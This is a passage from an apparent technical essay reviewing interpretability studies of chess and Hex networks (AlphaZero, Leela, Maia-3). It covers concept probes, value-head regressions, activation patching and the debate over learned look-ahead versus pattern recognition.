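The candidates then had to pass two tests, the first of which was whether another network could learn from them. Schut and colleagues took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same moves as the final version in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The comparison helps rule out vectors that merely track which side is winning. Such vectors would also satisfy the inequality,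 but training on positions chosen with them should help no more than training on random ones. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

Schut and colleagues also tested each concept for novelty by checking whether they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games. This test removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every thousand candidates passed both tests.

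The researchers had some reason to expect new ideas. In the last layer of the torso, positions from AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for positions from grandmaster games. The raw inputs barely differed (728 and 730). But the network had trained on AlphaZero's games, not human ones, so it might separate positions from AlphaZero's games more finely even if those games contained no better ideas.

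In the final test, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
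| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 (47 per cent) afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further to tempt Black into attacking it with a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move slightly exposes Black's king, so a queen sacrifice that would otherwise lose works a few moves later. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, and the grandmaster called the plan useful but "not natural". After studying the solutions, the grandmaster got two out of four puzzles on the concept right, up from none out of four.

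The experiment is too small to settle much. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, their tallies imply a standard error of at least 0.32, so the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests. They also didn't include a control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles, although they made that comparison for the student network. The players may therefore have just learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players of this standard already look for unobvious ideas.

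These concepts are more closely connected to AlphaZero's choices than Stockfish's terms are, because the method builds them from the plans that the search prefers. Schut and colleagues describe them as instrumental goals, which serve the final aim of getting the best result. But they don't help identify that aim, because the method would extract the same vectors from a program that sought only the recorded result.

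Other researchers can't easily check the new concepts in AlphaZero. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the approach to Leela, again combining the network with its tree search. Its code for finding and analysing the concepts is public.

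## Whether the value estimate uses the concepts that probes find

A network can contain a concept without using it. Suppose one activation tracks the mobility of White's pieces, but every later layer gives it a weight of zero. A probe would recover mobility perfectly, yet removing the activation would not change the network's estimate of who will win. This matters for the argument that board concepts count against reward-seeking, because its second step is that AlphaZero's choices depend on the concepts that probes recover.

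There is also evidence of such a gap in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) examines a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning. The researchers fitted several probes, then shifted the network's hidden state along each probe's direction and counted how often the agent's action changed to match. Most of these edits had little effect, even at the best strength the researchers could find. Edits based on a probe for the directions in which boxes would move had a strong effect, and those based on a probe for the agent's own directions had a mild one. A weak effect doesn't prove that a network ignores a concept, since it may hold the same information in several places, but it does mean that finding a concept with a probe isn't enough to show that the network uses it.

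### A formula for the value head's output

For AlphaZero, McGrath and colleagues approached the second job by predicting the value head's output from concepts:

$$\hat v(s) = \tanh\big(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{c}(s) + b\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{c}(s)$ lists the concept scores of position $s$, $\mathbf{w}$ gives each score a weight and $b$ is a constant. The scores come from Stockfish or from counting pieces, so the formula does not use the network's activations. For each checkpoint, McGrath and colleagues chose the weights that minimised the average absolute difference between $\hat v$ and $v$ over 100,000 positions. They avoided squared differences because these consistently made the piece weights too low. One possible reason is that squaring gives a lot of influence to positions in the middle of an exchange, where a side may be a queen ahead for only one move.

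The main version of the regression uses six of Stockfish's terms, which Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) explain in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*. Material adds up the pieces by type and location, while imbalance gives bonuses for particular combinations, most notably the bishop pair. Mobility counts the safe squares the pieces can move to, and space estimates how much of the centre is secure. Threats covers attacks on weak points, and king safety covers attacks on the king. McGrath and colleagues divided each term by its standard deviation, which makes the weights comparable.

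In this example, White is to move and is a knight ahead, but has an exposed king and less active pieces. The scores and weights below are invented, though the weights follow the order in which AlphaZero's concepts became important.

| Concept | Score for White | Weight early in training | Weight late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| King safety | −1.5 | 0 | 0.35 |
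| Mobility | −0.5 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Threats | −0.4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Space | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Imbalance | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

With $b = 0.03$, the early weights give $0.60 + 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.64$, and $\tanh(0.64)$ is about 0.56. The late weights give

$$1.08 - 0.525 - 0.15 - 0.10 + 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.345$$

and $\tanh(0.345)$ is about 0.33. The early formula sees little except the extra knight and rates White's position much more highly. If the late network's value head actually outputs 0.20, the formula's error for this position is 0.13, and the regression looks for weights that make such errors small on average.

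### The order in which concepts gain weight

In the first version of the study, from 2021, McGrath and colleagues reported that material began to matter to the value estimate at about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed at 32,000 steps, around when probes began to recover many of the same concepts from the torso.

The published version repeats the regression across three training runs and dates the changes more precisely. At the start of training, none of the six weights differs significantly from zero. The weights for material and space are significant from 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility become significant only after 8,000 steps and grow substantially only from 32,000. The two accounts of material are compatible, because a weight can differ significantly from zero long before it is large. McGrath and colleagues place most of the learning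 about material between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, with refinement afterwards.

The findings on space differ more between versions. Space emerges late with a fairly low weight in the first version, but is among the earliest concepts to emerge in the published version. Imbalance hardly matters in either. In the published version, it receives a small weight at 32,000 steps, which quickly falls back to about zero.

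AlphaZero's opening play changed soon after its value estimate began to reflect material. Human players especially favour four of Black's twenty possible replies to the advance of White's king's pawn. For the first 25,000 training steps, the policy head gave these four a combined probability of about 20 per cent, which is what they would get if it rated all twenty equally. By 60,000 steps, their combined probability was 80 per cent. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network could recognise good openings once it had the right concepts. That is plausible, but so much about the network improved during this period that the timing alone can't show which change caused which.

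McGrath and colleagues also ran a simpler regression on differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, using only positions where at least one of these differed. After 128,000 steps, the weights settled close to textbook piece values. Each weight is divided by the weight of a pawn, so a value head that barely responded to material could produce the same piece values. They therefore don't measure how much material matters compared with everything else. In the six-term regression, which is more informative on that point, McGrath and colleagues found material strongly indicative of the network's assessment.

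The main text of the published study doesn't report how closely either formula matches the value head. This omission matters because the formulas are surrogates, simple models that stand in for a complicated one, and Pálsson and Björnsson note that surrogates should be judged by their fidelity, or how well they reproduce the original's output. If the six terms accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in $v$, they would be a fair summary of how AlphaZero evaluates positions, but if they accounted for only 30 per cent, they would miss most of the evaluation. The $r^2$ above 0.75 for Stockfish's total score doesn't provide the missing figure, because it measures how well AlphaZero's activations predict Stockfish's score, not how well Stockfish's terms predict $v$.

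### Why the weights don't reveal the mechanism

Even a perfect fit would not show how the network computes $v$. Training pushes $v$ towards the expected result, so a regression on $v$ should produce roughly the same weights as a regression on results. Tomašev and colleagues had already obtained near-textbook piece values from the results of standard games, without using a value head. The weights therefore show that $v$ has become a sensible forecast, but any other sensible forecast would give much the same weights, however the program computed it.

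A toy network shows how the regression can mislead. It has two activations, $z_1$ for mobility and $z_2$ for material, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Its output is $v = \tanh(0.5\,z_2)$. Suppose the two activations have a correlation of 0.8 in human games. A probe on $z_1$ recovers mobility with an $r^2$ of 1, and a regression of $v$ on mobility alone gives a weight of about $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. Both methods make mobility look important, even though changing $z_1$ has no effect on $v$.

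Adding material to the regression would fix this, because mobility's weight would then drop to zero. McGrath and colleagues guarded against confusing their six concepts with one another by including all six in the regression, but they could not do the same for concepts missing from their list. The weight for king safety might partly reflect some other quantity that AlphaZero computes and that usually accompanies a safe king.

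The position is the only input to AlphaZero's network, so if the regression shows $v$ rising with material across thousands of positions, the network must respond to something about the pieces that correlates with material. We don't know whether that response uses the same activations that the probes read.

### Why some concepts fade in the late layers

The later layers provide some evidence, because the value head does very little computation. It combines the 256 numbers for each square, sets negative results to zero, takes one weighted sum over the board and applies tanh. Almost everything that $v$ depends on must therefore be in usable form by the end of the torso.

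In well-trained networks, the probes' scores for three of Stockfish's terms, material, imbalance and threats, peak in an early layer and then drop in later ones. The drop for material appears only after about 100,000 training steps. As AlphaZero became stronger, its activations matched Stockfish's threats term more closely at first, then less closely.

McGrath and colleagues offer two explanations. The network may use the information in further computations and then discard it, or it may keep the information in a more complicated form that a linear probe can't recover. In either case, they think these concepts are probably intermediate results that help later layers but don't feed directly into the move probabilities or the value estimate. Each layer adds its output to its input, so information tends to persist unless later layers write over it or mix it with something else. A third possibility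 is that the network spreads the information over too many activations for the sparse probes to pick up.

It may seem odd that material has a large weight in the regression while fading from the layer that the value head reads. But a network can make full use of a concept and leave it harder to recover. Suppose an early layer stores material $M$ and five other independent concepts separately, all with a variance of 1. The last layer keeps only an overall assessment,

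$$E = M + 0.5\,(K_1 + K_2 + K_3 + K_4 + K_5)$$

A probe that reads $M$ from $E$ can reach an $r^2$ of at most $1/(1 + 5 \times 0.25)$, or 0.44, compared with 1 in the early layer, even though material remains the largest single influence on the assessment.

Stockfish's material term differs from a simple piece count because it depends partly on where the pieces stand. Chess writers had already noticed that AlphaZero judges material differently. The earlier probing results showed that the difference in piece counts becomes easier to recover in deeper layers. So the late layers may encode who has more pieces while dropping details of Stockfish's valuation that AlphaZero doesn't need.

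Imbalance is a simpler case. Probes can recover it from early layers but not from the last layer of the torso, and its weight in the regression is close to zero. These two different measurements both indicate that it plays no direct part in $v$. It is the best example in AlphaZero of a concept that a probe can find but the value estimate hardly seems to use, at least as Stockfish defines it.

### Concepts and play in Hex

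A program that uses a concept should also act on it when it matters, so another test is to look at the program's behaviour. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues tried this with an AlphaZero-style program for Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. They studied nine patterns that Hex players know. The simplest is the bridge, in which two pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one of these cells, the player can connect the pieces by taking the other.

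For each pattern, they fitted probes to 2,500 boards with and without it. As a control task, they fitted probes to boards on which they had moved every cell, using the same rearrangement each time. This keeps the information but makes it meaningless in Hex. They then built 100 test boards per pattern on which the program wins if it responds correctly and loses if it doesn't. In the bridge test, for instance, the opponent plays in one of the bridge's two empty cells and the program must answer in the other.

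By the end of training, the program could use all the helpful patterns to win. It did worse with patterns that mark moves to avoid. A dead cell can't affect the result whichever side fills it, so moving there wastes a turn, but the finished program did so in a quarter of the tests. The probes also detected dead cells less well than most other patterns. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the program has no reason to avoid wasted moves when they don't change the result, much as AlphaZero sometimes captured its own queen in games it was already winning.

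In these results, what the probes recover generally agrees with what the program does, but the two did not improve at the same time. Across 21 checkpoints, play on the test boards generally began to improve before the probes did, and the tree search passed the tests before the policy head could pass them alone. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search finds the patterns first and the network learns them later, as the policy head is trained to imitate the search. This is plausible because the test boards are close to the end of the game, where a search can often reach a finished position and score it exactly.

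For a time, then, the program's moves fit a pattern that its network barely represented. This is the reverse of the worry that a network represents concepts it doesn't use, and it makes good play weak evidence about what the network represents. Similarly, search may be part of the reason a chess program shelters its king.

The study also found that patterns that decide the game immediately are easiest to recover from the final layers, while patterns with only a long-term effect are best represented in the middle layers. Lovering and colleagues see a similar division in AlphaZero's chess network, where check is clearest in late layers and imbalance in earlier ones. This fits the idea that long-term concepts are inputs to later computations.

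All of the experiment's test boards for helpful patterns involve stopping an opponent who is about to win, so a program could pass many of them with a general habit of blocking. Lovering and colleagues didn't check whether the program misplays the particular boards on which its network fails to register a pattern, and they don't claim that the representations cause the play. Their tests concern moves and don't measure the value head's output.

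### Hiding and editing concepts

In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) tested how important individual concepts are to Stockfish's neural network, which outputs only an evaluation of the position and so resembles a value head without a policy head. They retrained the network several times, each time leaving out every training position that showed a particular concept, such as one side alone having a queen or a bishop pair. They then had the retrained versions play games and used the loss of playing strength as an indication of the missing concept's importance. For comparison, they also tested having exactly five pawns on dark squares, a concept they expected to be useless.

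They concluded that a linear probe's accuracy is a somewhat unreliable guide to a concept's importance. More flexible probes helped, as did checking how well a probe could still recover a concept after they had hidden it from training. This check is useful because a probe may succeed even when learning the concept would not have helped the network in training. For example, the input includes each queen's location, so a probe may detect that only one side has a queen simply because the early layers pass that information along.

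Pálsson and Björnsson's result is a reason for caution about AlphaZero, but they didn't test AlphaZero itself. Stockfish's network has only a few layers, and they probed only the second. They skipped the first because much of the input is still easy to recover there. Removing all positions with a bishop pair from the training data also removes anything else the network could have learned from them, so the loss of strength isn't due only to losing the concept.

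A more direct test would edit the concept inside a finished network. If a probe computes $\mathbf{u}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + b$ from the activations $\mathbf{z}$, replacing them with

$$\mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{z} + \alpha\,\frac{\mathbf{u}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert^2}$$

raises the probe's output by exactly $\alpha$. The remaining layers then run as usual and produce a new $v$. For a small edit, the change in $v$ is approximately

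$$\alpha\,\frac{\mathbf{u}^{\top}\nabla_{\mathbf{z}}\,v}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert^2}$$

If this is near zero across many positions, the layers above make little use of the direction the probe found, even if the probe's $r^2$ is high.

The regression predicts how much an edit should change $v$. With the invented late weight of 0.90 for material, adding one standard deviation of material to a position with $v = 0.10$ should raise $v$ to about 0.76. If the edit produced 0.70, that would suggest that the network's evaluation depends on the activations the probe reads. If it produced 0.12, that would suggest that material affects $v$ in some other way. Edits of the same size in random directions would show how much $v$ moves when the activations change arbitrarily.

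Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on AlphaZero, Leela or a similar network, even though Leela's network is freely available. The closest work changes activations in Leela and measures the effect on its moves. Sandmann and colleagues derived safety-related directions from Leela's preferences among moves, steered the network along them, and counted how many puzzles it then solved. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) also analyses the policy network. Karvonen's edits to a chess-playing language model used the probes' own directions and changed its moves, but that model has no value head.

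Results about moves don't automatically apply to $v$. Sandmann and colleagues looked at puzzles that a middle layer of Leela's network solves but the final policy output gets wrong. In 97.0 per cent of these puzzles, the value head gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the policy head's preferred move. The two heads can favour different moves even though they share a torso, so a concept might strongly affect one and barely affect the other.

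The edited activations in the missing experiment might match no real position, and a null result would also be hard to interpret. Researchers have found that when they erase a concept from one layer of a language model, later layers can partly reconstruct it from what is left.

### What each view could claim

If edits changed $v$ as the regression predicts, they would support the second step of the argument that board concepts count against reward-seeking, but only for the concepts edited. Proponents could then say that AlphaZero chooses moves partly because of how it represents material or king safety. They would still need a reason to think that this dependence reveals an aim, since the search uses $v$ to get a result, and a player seeking the recorded result would use it in the same way. If the edits did not change $v$, the argument would lose its best examples. Its proponents could still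 claim that $v$ depends on the board, but the network's inputs guarantee this, so it is little evidence about motive.

People who think the concepts show only what predicts winning should expect the edits to change the value estimate, because gradient descent favours features that improve that prediction. If an edit has no effect, the concept might be a by-product of some other computation, or it might serve the policy head, which uses the same torso. That result would count against a simple version of their account of why the concepts are there, but it would not weaken their main conclusion, because a concept that does not affect the value estimate is even weaker evidence of the program's goals.

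The experiment's results neither support nor undermine the view that chess can't separate the win from the reward signal, because a program with either aim would need the same value estimates. Either program should lower $v$ when its king is in danger, and can ignore Stockfish's imbalance term if it has a better way to value two bishops.

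## Whether the networks look ahead

AlphaZero's tree search looks ahead by design, but its network might not. In a single pass, the network could estimate who is winning using only features of the current position, such as material and king safety, or it could also work out what is likely to happen next. Looking ahead would help in training, because the value head is trained to predict how the game will end and the policy head is trained to match a search that has already examined hundreds of continuations.

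The answer bears on motives because adding up features doesn't look much like pursuing an aim, whereas comparing possible futures does.

### Early signs in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues found two signs of look-ahead in AlphaZero's network. One came from a concept called mate threat, which is true if the opponent could give checkmate with a single move. A programmer would compute it by trying each of the opponent's moves and checking whether the king could escape. For most concepts, probe accuracy stopped rising after about layer 10, but for mate threat it kept rising through the whole torso. In the first version of the study, they concluded that the network itself looks at least one move ahead instead of leaving this to the search. In the published version, they write only that the network "arguably" encodes some one-step planning.

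The other sign came from a probe's mistakes. McGrath and colleagues took the probe that predicts Stockfish's total score from layer 10 of the fully trained network, and examined the 0.05 per cent of test positions (about 15) where its errors were largest. In 12 of them the probe's prediction favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange. AlphaZero's network needs to allow for the next capture because its search can stop halfway through an exchange, whereas Stockfish searches deeper during exchanges, so its evaluation doesn't need to. McGrath and colleagues didn't pick this combination of concept, layer and checkpoint for its striking result, as it was the first they examined in this way.

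Both signs are weak evidence of looking ahead. A queen under attack is a fact about the current board as well as a prediction about the next move, and the network could detect many mate threats from the attacked squares around the king. McGrath and colleagues also did not test whether the network uses either piece of information. A better test needs positions where the current board is misleading and the reason for the right move appears only later.

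### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* uses such positions to test Leela's smaller transformer without tree search. A slightly smaller Leela network that plays straight from its policy head is rated above 2600 on Lichess, far better than most amateurs. The transformer is easier to study because each square has its own 768 numbers in every layer. The policy head scores a move using only the final numbers for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, called the target square. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves in the numbers for those moves' squares.

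Here each side's turn counts as a separate move, so the player's next turn after the opponent's reply is the third move. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, checking the king on h8. Black's only legal reply is to take the knight with a pawn, which opens the h-file. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. After two moves White has lost a knight for nothing, so anyone who judged the first move by counting pieces at that point would reject it.

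Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a principal variation of at least three moves. They discarded any puzzle in which a tiny Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10 per cent probability to any move the player needed to find, or the larger network gave any of those moves less than 50 per cent. They also required the opponent's reply to be easy to predict, so that there would be one clear continuation to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained. The first two moves have the same target square in 83 per cent of them, compared with 47 per cent before filtering, mostly because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it.

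The results therefore apply to a small set of positions where look-ahead would be especially useful and where the network finds the answer. In a comment on an essay about the work, Jenner said the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions. The filter also leaves out puzzles that a middle layer solves but the final output gets wrong. Sandmann and colleagues studied these puzzles.

### Patching one square at a time

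Activation patching measures how much a network's output depends on one part of its activations. The researchers take a position in which a knight move wins and create a second version with a small change that makes the move bad. They run the network on the altered position and save its activations. They then run it on the original, but after one layer they replace the 768 numbers for a single square with the saved ones and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the network now gives the knight move a much lower probability, the replaced numbers held information the network needed.

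To find the altered positions, Jenner and colleagues tried adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece, which gave a few hundred candidates per puzzle. They kept changes that cut the larger network's probability for the right move to below 10 per cent but barely affected the tiny network. This selects for changes with subtle consequences. In the knight puzzle, the altered square is h6, which lies between h4 and the king. (They had first retrained the network slightly to work without the previous positions, which would have been hard to alter consistently. It played as well as before.)

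They measured each effect in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct move. In the knight puzzle, replacing the numbers for h6 has the largest effect in the early layers because the two positions differ there. In the last layers, the largest effect comes from g6, where the knight lands, because the policy head reads that square directly. In the middle layers, h4 becomes important, even though it is empty and only matters two moves later.

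The same pattern holds across the whole set. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowers the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle from any of the 61 squares other than the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. These effects averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50 per cent to 37. This is a demanding control because it compares one square chosen in advance with the most influential of 61 others.

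The second move's target square was not similarly important when it differed from the first move's. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the opponent's reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or that removing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

### From the third move back to the first

If the network stores something about the rook move on h4, it must get that information to g6 in time for the policy head to use it. In a transformer, squares exchange information through attention heads, and this network has 24 in each of its 15 layers. A head computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for every pair of squares and sends square $i$ the sum

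$$\mathbf{o}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{64} A_{ij}\, M\,\mathbf{h}_j$$

where $\mathbf{h}_j$ holds the numbers for square $j$ and $M$ is a fixed matrix that the head has learned. Each head therefore has 4,096 weights per position.

Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one attention head at a time. Patching L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect on the policy head. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, L12H12's largest attention weight was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. In the knight puzzle, this is the weight from h4 to g6.

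They then set only that weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, equivalent to its probability falling from 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. But the large effects occur in a minority of puzzles, so other routes must carry the information in many of the rest.

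Jenner and colleagues also looked for signs that the network computes what the third move would achieve. They found 78 attention heads whose weights follow the moves of one kind of piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move is a rook move to h4, the rook heads could work out what a rook on h4 would attack. To test this, they took the heads for the piece making the third move and blocked the information leaving its target square, except for information going to the square the piece would come from. They used puzzles that continue beyond the third move, so that the move had further consequences to work out. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, made little difference.

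These effects are weaker when the first two moves land on different squares. In those puzzles, L12H12's other weights matter more than the one from the third move to the first, so the head may have a different function there. The finding is limited because its clearest mechanism mostly concerns sacrifices. Jenner told Filan in *38.3*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that some puzzles in the filtered set showed no effect.

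### Reading the third move

The remaining experiment uses a probe to read the third move from the torso. The probe is bilinear, meaning that it scores pairs of squares instead of taking one weighted sum. Given the first move's target square $t_1$, it estimates the probability that the third move lands on square $y$:

$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \frac{\exp\big(\mathbf{h}_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, \mathbf{h}_{t_1}\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(\mathbf{h}_{y'}^{\top} U^{\top} V\, \mathbf{h}_{t_1}\big)}$$

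The probe learns the matrices $U$ and $V$, each with 32 rows and 768 columns. It computes its scores the way an attention head computes part of its weights. In the knight puzzle, the probe compares g6 with all 64 squares and should give h4 the highest score. A second probe of the same kind then predicts the square the piece comes from.

Jenner and colleagues trained the probes on 70 per cent of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. After layer 12, the first probe identified the third move's target square with 92 per cent accuracy. On a copy of the network with random parameters, its accuracy was only 15 per cent. The probe uses the same two matrices for every puzzle, so the network must represent that square in a similar way across many tactics.

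The probe can't show that the network uses this information. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often harmed the network's play, but that other changes to the activations had similarly large effects. Nobody on the project managed to add a direction that made the network choose a move suited to a different future. The patching and attention experiments do show that the network uses the information, but they need more interpretation to count as evidence of look-ahead. The case for look-ahead depends on all these results pointing to the same square.

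### What the value head adds

Most of these measurements concern the policy head. In an appendix, Jenner and colleagues repeated the patching and attention experiments using the value head's probability of a win and found the same pattern. The third move's target square was unusually important in the middle layers, and blocking the same attention weights had large effects. Blocking those in attention head L12H12 lowered the log odds of winning by 0.49 on average, about as large an effect as before, although another attention head, in layer 14, stood out more. The probe reads the torso that the policy and value heads share, so it has no separate version for the value head.

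These results show that Leela's value estimate depends on what the network stores on the squares of future moves. This comes close to the missing test of whether the value estimate uses the concepts that probes find. But patching replaces everything stored on a square at once, so it can't isolate the effect of a concept such as king safety.

### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* extends the work to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Cruz groups puzzles by where the moves land, giving each new target square the next number. The knight puzzle is 112, because the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4. Across puzzles of different lengths, the importance of the last square in a run of three moves seems to depend on the pattern:

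| Pattern | What happens | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | Strong |
| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| ACC | The player moves to the square the opponent just moved to | Weak |

The order holds for moves 1 to 3 and 3 to 5, and roughly for moves 5 to 7. The head L12H12 follows similar patterns and sometimes carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's square. It matters most in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more in other lines. Cruz infers that the network reuses general mechanisms at different distances into the future. However, the patterns have exceptions, and they still need to be tested on new puzzles because Cruz derived them from the same puzzles that illustrate them.

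Patching the square of the seventh move has a small effect in most groups of puzzles, and a probe for that move does only slightly better on the trained network than on one with random parameters. The abstract's claim that the network processes information "up to seven moves ahead" is therefore true only in a weak sense.

Probes can find the opponent's moves, which are the second and fourth in the line, but patching their squares has no significant direct effect when those squares are distinct from the others. The fourth move is also harder to read than the fifth, which depends on it. These results would be odd if the network played through the line in order. The network may instead work out the key squares of a tactic together, although it might also store the opponent's moves in a form that these methods miss.

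Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles with one best line. They used "look-ahead" to mean representing future moves along that line, and "search" to mean comparing several lines. Cruz looked for signs of search, which required puzzles with two promising first moves, each given at least 30 per cent in the policy output and followed by a predictable continuation. Only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. L12H12 seemed to carry information within each line separately.

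This is good evidence that the network holds information about two lines at once, but weaker evidence that it compares them. The policy head's probabilities must add up to 1, so anything that lowers one move's probability raises the others. Suppose two moves have probabilities of 50 and 40 per cent, and patching lowers the second move's score by 1 before the network converts scores to probabilities. The first move rises to 67 per cent, although its own score hasn't changed.

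An unpublished test that Jenner described to Filan avoids this problem because it used the network's evaluation instead of its move probabilities. In a few positions with two ways to start a mating attack, interfering with either one left the evaluation high, but interfering with both made it drop. We would expect this if the network based its evaluation on the better of the two lines. Jenner's team didn't find a way to repeat the test across many puzzles, so the evidence is only suggestive.

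### Calculation or multi-move patterns

A critic of the work argues in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the network may only have learned to recognise patterns that span several moves. It could learn from many examples that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8 and a rook is ready to reach the h-file. At first it would sometimes suggest the move in positions where the move fails. With more training it would learn the exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4, or a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check.

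A network that recognises the pattern without calculating would also need information about h4, so patching h4 would harm its play just as much. The critic thinks the two kinds of network would generalise differently. A network that calculates could handle a defence that was new to it in that setting by working out the bishop's reply to the rook move, while one that recognises patterns would need the exception in its training data.

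To test this, the critic collected 193,704 composed chess problems from the website of a German association. Composers try to make the first move hard to guess, and their positions look different from those in ordinary games. The critic removed problems with made-up rules, checked the solutions with Stockfish and kept only positions with a single winning move. This left 1,895 problems, all with White to move and win. Leela's policy head chose the right first move in slightly more than half of them.

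The critic then checked whether the value head's output was consistent with the network having calculated the win. A person who finds a forced mate becomes almost certain of winning, and finds long mates harder than short ones. Leela's network, however, got the first move right more often in longer mates. It estimated White's chance of winning at about 40 per cent in the mating problems it solved, whatever the length of the mate, and about 30 per cent in those it failed. When White was far behind in material, the average estimate fell to zero, even though White was winning and the network had chosen the right move.

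A rough estimate shows how much look-ahead is consistent with these figures. Suppose the network gives a 100 per cent chance of winning when it has found the mate and 30 per cent otherwise, as in the problems it fails. An average of 40 per cent would then mean that it found the mate in about one in seven of the problems it solved. The critic accepts that the results fit a mixture of mostly pattern recognition and some calculation, but thinks deliberate calculation cannot account for a substantial part of the network's skill.

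Jenner replied that the problems might be too hard. The network may choose the right first move because it looks natural, without finding the reason for it. Jenner and colleagues had used the tiny network to filter out such lucky guesses. The critic had considered doing the same, but worried that it would select problems that are unusually bad for this type of network. Jenner also thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, but objected to the phrase "ruled out", since the critic had also tested a narrow set of positions.

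They also disagreed about whether the distinction is sharp. Jenner described a continuum of generality. A network might learn that a bishop can block a rook's mate on h4, on any square of the h-file, or anywhere on the board, and might then apply the same mechanism to a trapped queen. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle, with most of its parameters storing patterns. The critic regarded all of these as pattern recognition and used "look-ahead" only for the ability to imagine a new position and see what is there.

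The critic's experiment is good evidence that the network rarely calculates a composed problem through to mate. It is weaker evidence about short forcing lines in ordinary games, where Jenner and colleagues found that the value estimate does depend on the third move's square. A single probe works across thousands of puzzles, and some heads do similar work at different distances, which suggests that the network has something more general than a separate pattern for each tactic. But its reliance on particular kinds of capture and on checkmate is what one would expect if that generality is limited. Cruz similarly concludes that the experiments can't settle whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

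Newer work on another chess transformer gives the critic some support. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied Maia-3, which predicts the moves of human players and takes their rating as an input. Litman removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn, at ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much this changed the score of a given move. Litman then averaged the heads' layer numbers, weighted by these changes, to show how deep in the network the relevant computation takes place. At higher ratings, the computation moved deeper for every type of move tested.

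Compared with the shift for the best other move in the same positions, the shift for the mating move was 0.15 layers larger for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, differences small enough to be noise. One might expect the shift to grow with the length of the mate if the extra skill came from looking further ahead. Sacrifices, which gave the clearest signs of look-ahead in Leela, showed no detectable extra shift. However, Litman measured where the computation happens, not how many moves it covers, and a network trained to imitate people may need to calculate less than one trained to match a search.

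### The standard behind the look-ahead

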